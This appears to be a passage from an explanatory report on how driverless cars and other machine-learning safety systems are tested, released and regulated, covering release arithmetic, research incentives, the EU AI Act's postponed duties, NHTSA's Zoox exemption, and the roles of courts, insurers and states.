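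This arithmetic can favor releasing cars that are still more dangerous than human drivers. Cars 10% more dangerous would cause 37 more deaths a year if they drove 1% of miles, and later gains would easily outweigh those deaths. Kalra herself asks whether to allow the cars on the road when they are "like teenage drivers". Most people would want a firmer limit, which would have to be justified on ethical grounds because the model provides no reason for one.

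### Four doubts about early release

A rule that allows cars to be sold once they are "10% safer" than human drivers requires a way to measure that difference. If a company's cars caused 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would need about 25 billion miles of driving for an even chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence, which would take about 120 years at four million miles a week. Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that test-driving alone isn't enough, and RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A reduction in injuries is easier to demonstrate because injuries are much more common than deaths. At the human injury rate in Waymo's benchmark, about 72 million miles would be enough for the same test. Waymo has driven nearly four times that distance, though mostly after release.

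Waymo's record, built with a few thousand taxis, also shows that driverless cars can become much safer than human drivers without mass release. In RAND's example, the cars improve steadily for 15 years, but real software sometimes gets worse, as Waymo's did around school buses in 2025.

The benefits and risks may also fall on different people. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the example of a technology that reduces deaths overall but kills more cyclists, which society might find unacceptable. It also points out that counting only total lives saved is a purely utilitarian judgement. On Waymo's figures, this trade-off hasn't occurred, since injury crashes with pedestrians fell even more than injury crashes overall. The possibility is still a good reason to publish results for each group of road users, and a regulator could require that without delaying anyone.

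The last doubt is about public reaction. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. In the simple calculation, releasing a year earlier saves about 22,000 lives by 2070, while a five-year setback to adoption loses about 118,000. Releasing a year early would therefore lose more lives than it saves, on average, if it raised the chance of such a setback by more than about one in five. Cruise's crash in 2023 is some evidence of how likely a setback is. It badly damaged Cruise, but Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025. A crash that killed a child, or one at a company with no safer rival, might have had wider effects.

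Kalra herself thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect". *The Enemy of Good* makes a strong case against demanding perfection, but a much weaker one for letting a company sell a car today because the company claims it is slightly safer. The company can't prove that claim, and the lives saved would depend on improvements that haven't happened yet. Releasing a small fleet and expanding it as evidence accumulates gets much of the benefit of early learning while exposing fewer people to the cars' mistakes.

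### What researchers choose to study

Researchers have incentives too. A new network that beats the best benchmark score is publishable, while an argument that one detector is safe on one kind of road takes longer and interests fewer people. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada suspected that researchers were rushing to put machine learning into safety-critical systems and neglecting to check whether the results were safe. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (2021), they tested whether these incentives had skewed the literature.

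They searched selected conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 for papers with both a safety term and a machine learning term in the title, and added some relevant papers they already knew. They found 140 relevant papers. Of these, 38 were about using machine learning in safety-critical systems, 36 were about the safety of systems that contain it, and 74 used it as a tool for analysing safety, for example to find patterns in accident records. A few papers counted in more than one category.

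| Research community | Using learned components | Assuring their safety | Analysing safety with machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 14 | 15 | 51 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Machine learning | 23 | 19 | 11 |

(These columns add up to slightly more than the overall totals, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Askarpour and colleagues called the balance "too good to be true". They reasoned that many papers on topics such as steering a car with a neural network never mention safety in their titles, so the search would miss them. They then searched two vehicle conferences for machine learning terms alone, assuming that anything about vehicles is safety-critical. They found no papers on assuring the safety of learned components in six years of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium, and only a couple in the International Conference on Intelligent Transportation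 Systems.

This only partly supports their suspicion. The team found no large gap in their main search, and they chose the two vehicle conferences afterwards because they expected to find one there. For the second search they also used a looser test, which counted ordinary machine learning papers as uses in safety-critical systems. Researchers who work on assurance may publish elsewhere, such as at safety conferences. The team conclude that machine learning and software engineering researchers tend to ignore the effect of machine learning on safety, but their own table lists more papers by software engineers on assurance than on use. They acknowledge that their hypothesis would have held before 2020 but that assurance research rose that year.

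The vehicle result still suggests that the people designing learned driving systems seldom came across assurance research at their own conferences. In 2025 the National Academies pointed to newer meetings, such as the Conference on Robot Learning, that could help bring the two communities together, and called for graduate courses that combine machine learning with safety engineering. Counting papers is a crude measure, though, because one good method for testing pedestrian detectors could be worth more than 50 papers on building them.

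### Cheap to extend, expensive to prove

Once a company has a working model, trying it on a new road, patient or machine costs little, but proving it safe there can cost almost as much as it did the first time, and sometimes more. The SMIRK team identified 2,430 combinations of conditions for a pedestrian detector that worked only in clear daylight. Including night and rain would raise that to 9,720, even though the only change to the product might be a new sentence in the manual. The company can easily forecast the revenue from extending the product, but nobody can reliably estimate the cost of an accident that hasn't happened.

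The model may also fail after changes that look trivial. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a panel at an SAE conference, gives the example of a model trained in simulation on high-resolution images that fails because the real camera has a lower resolution. The panel recommends treating readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a successful prototype. Investors see the prototype first, and they can learn very little from a good demonstration about how much testing remains.

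Money already spent adds to the pressure, although economists would say it shouldn't. GM's $10 billion was gone whether or not Cruise carried another passenger, so the decision to continue should have depended only on what further spending would bring. Executives who have promised a return on such a sum may find this hard to accept, but GM eventually stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis despite what it had already spent.

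Competition is probably a stronger force. The first company to enter a city gains customers and data, and everyone can see that it was first, but few customers can tell whether its product is safer than a rival's. Buyers can't use the PARTS results to compare carmakers' emergency brakes, and hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model before anyone had published a thorough outside test. A company gets little reward for paying for good evidence when customers can't tell it from bad evidence.

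Some of the demand comes from real need. Li and colleagues cite labour shortages, ageing populations and pressure to raise productivity, and say a flexible robot could cover for missing staff at a small firm. An imperfect program can do a lot of good where specialists are scarce, as in the Thai eye clinics.

The comparison is harder for goods vehicles, because professionals already drive them, mostly on relatively safe freeways. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) calculates that a driverless heavy truck would have to drive 2.6 million miles without a crash to show at 99% confidence that it was safer than a human driver. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* puts the figure for cars at about 0.7 million miles (1.1 million kilometres). To show the same for fatal crashes, a truck would need 241 million miles without one and a car about 300 million. These figures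 imply that, per mile, trucks crash about a quarter as often as cars but have slightly more fatal crashes, so a good record on minor crashes would be especially poor evidence that a driverless truck was safe.

### Europe postpones its duties for products

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It classes AI safety components of products as high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation and meet requirements for accuracy and human oversight, among other duties.

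The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties for products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. For high-risk systems that are not part of regulated products, such as software for screening job applicants, it postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

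The official reason is that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Without standards, a maker of surgical software would have had to guess what evidence would satisfy the law and might have spent heavily on the wrong tests. Politicians also wanted to help European companies compete. According to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna, whose country chaired the negotiations among member states, described the change as a step towards competitiveness.

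In a joint opinion announced in January, the EU's two data protection bodies supported simpler procedures but said that these must not lower the protection of fundamental rights (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They acknowledged practical difficulties but warned that delay was risky when AI was changing so fast, and they asked lawmakers to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency (Pingen). They were more concerned with rights than with physical injury. A year's delay is easier to defend for physical safety, because existing product laws, including the one on medical devices, still apply in the meantime.

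The exemption for products already on sale is more worrying. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a product before the deadline, it can go on selling identical units without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. This rewards a company for releasing a product by July 2028 and then leaving it unchanged, even if it later discovers a better version. Locking a learned model is often good practice, but a maker should do it to keep the evidence valid, not to keep an exemption.

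The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Its preamble excludes AI intended solely for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, and leaves the provider to determine the intended purpose. A camera that stops a garage door from hitting people would count, but one that only recognises the owner's car would not. The definition still covers any component whose failure endangers people, so a company tempted to describe a safety feature as a convenience shouldn't escape the rules by relabelling alone.

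Most of these duties never applied directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, EU lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write the rules for each sector. The amendment treats machinery, such as industrial robots, the same way. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* says that protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". That will be true if the Commission writes equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028, as it now must. There is reason to doubt that it will meet this deadline, since late standards led to the amendment in the first place.

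### Washington removes old rules before writing new ones

US federal vehicle standards assume a human driver and, as Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) pointed out, do not address automated driving systems. A driverless car with ordinary controls can therefore meet the standards without any federal test of how it drives, but one without a brake pedal or mirrors needs an exemption even if it drives well.

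The Trump administration has made such exemptions easier to get. In April 2025 NHTSA opened one of its exemption programmes to vehicles built in the United States, and in August it used that programme to let Amazon's Zoox demonstrate a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. On July 30, 2026, it granted Zoox a broader exemption that allows paid rides. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026). Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time, and the two-year limit of 5,000 is larger than Waymo's whole fleet in November 2026.

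In June 2026 NHTSA also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, which would help Tesla's Cybercab. The agency says that such vehicles would still have to meet the same braking performance requirements, and that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes this and similar changes.

These changes are reasonable in themselves, since a car without a driver doesn't need mirrors, but the federal government has no standard for the driving that a human would otherwise do. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reports that NHTSA acknowledged in the Zoox ruling that its authority over driverless vehicles is limited. If a car has no controls, a firefighter also can't drive it out of the road, and NHTSA has complained that driverless cars get in the way of emergency crews.

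In Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described the agency's plan to fill the gap. NHTSA will first ask for comments on which "behavioral competencies" a driverless car should have and how to test them. It aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Zoox exemption expires in July 2028, so thousands of Zoox vehicles could be carrying passengers before the standard exists.

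Morrison wants objective tests, so that a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. US law requires federal vehicle standards to be objective, and predictable rules are fair to companies. But a fixed test works less well for learned driving software than for a part such as a brake pedal, because engineers who know the scenarios in advance can train the software on them. A pass would then be weak evidence of how the vehicle handles scenes outside the test. The National Academies suggest that an expert committee regularly change and randomise the scenarios to prevent this. They also note that a United Nations regulation already tests automated lane-keeping on a standard set of scenarios. NHTSA might be able to combine the two ideas by publishing the types of situation and the pass mark, and drawing the exact distances and speeds at random on the day of the test.

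Scoring the tests will be difficult too. Li and colleagues note that a safe driver sometimes breaks a traffic rule, for example by crossing a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. Their panel would have companies disclose which principles take priority when they conflict. This would help regulators, but a company whose car learned to drive from examples may not know the car's priorities well enough to write them down.

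The National Academies committee thinks manufacturers should have to demonstrate that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used, whereas regulators now often investigate after an accident. It also wants an independent, publicly funded body to collect reports of crashes and near misses and publish its analyses. This national record would include, for example, a car that drove into an empty construction zone without hitting anyone.

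### Who can slow things down

A missing standard can restrain companies or free them, depending on what the law lets them do while they wait for it. An aircraft maker needs approval before it can install a system, so the lack of an agreed method for certifying neural networks keeps these networks out of the most critical functions. In Europe, the EU postponed duties under the AI Act because the standards for it were missing, and the products stayed on sale. One international committee published a technical report on AI in safety functions in early 2024, and a joint group is drafting a specification with actual requirements, which the National Academies expect to become the foundation for standards in several industries.

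A court can find a product defective even if no standard covers it. The Miami verdict against Tesla gave every maker of driver-assistance systems a reason to check that drivers are paying attention. However, lawsuits come only after someone has been hurt, and victims may struggle to show that a learned component caused the injury, as the TruDi cases illustrate.

In the opinion column *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. There is a reasonable argument that liability could hold back a product that saves lives. A driverless car company can be sued for each crash its cars cause, but nobody pays it for the crashes they prevent. It is also a more attractive defendant than the thousands of individual drivers it replaces, because it has far more money.

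A taxi company, though, does gain financially from preventing crashes, because every taxi needs insurance and a safer fleet should cost less to insure. Waymo's low rate of injury claims would give it a large advantage over a human-driven competitor if juries treated its crashes no more harshly than those of human drivers. The reward is weaker for a product like a sepsis alert, whose maker doesn't pay when a hospital misses a case.

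Insurers can also act before anyone is hurt. Li and colleagues report that insurers and large buyers are increasingly asking how to evaluate and monitor learned systems. An insurer must price the risk, so it has a direct interest in evidence that a regulator might not demand. But it can price the risk well only for uses with a claims history. When a company extends its product to freeways, the insurer has no more data on the new use than anyone else.

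State governments have more direct power. California took Waymo off its freeways without waiting for NHTSA, and Zoox still had to satisfy state regulators after it got its federal exemption, according to Just Auto. Driverless trucks have faced public wariness and even lawsuits as they move from testing to regular use, and states are now writing rules for them (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). States can respond faster than Congress, where a 2017 bill for a national framework passed the House but never became law. But a company may face different rules in each state, which is a problem for a truck that crosses several state borders in a day.

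Cities usually have less control. In 2017 many were competing to host driverless car tests, hoping to attract a new industry. Those that later changed their minds often found that the decision was not theirs to make. San Francisco complained about Cruise, for example, but California still widened the company's permit.
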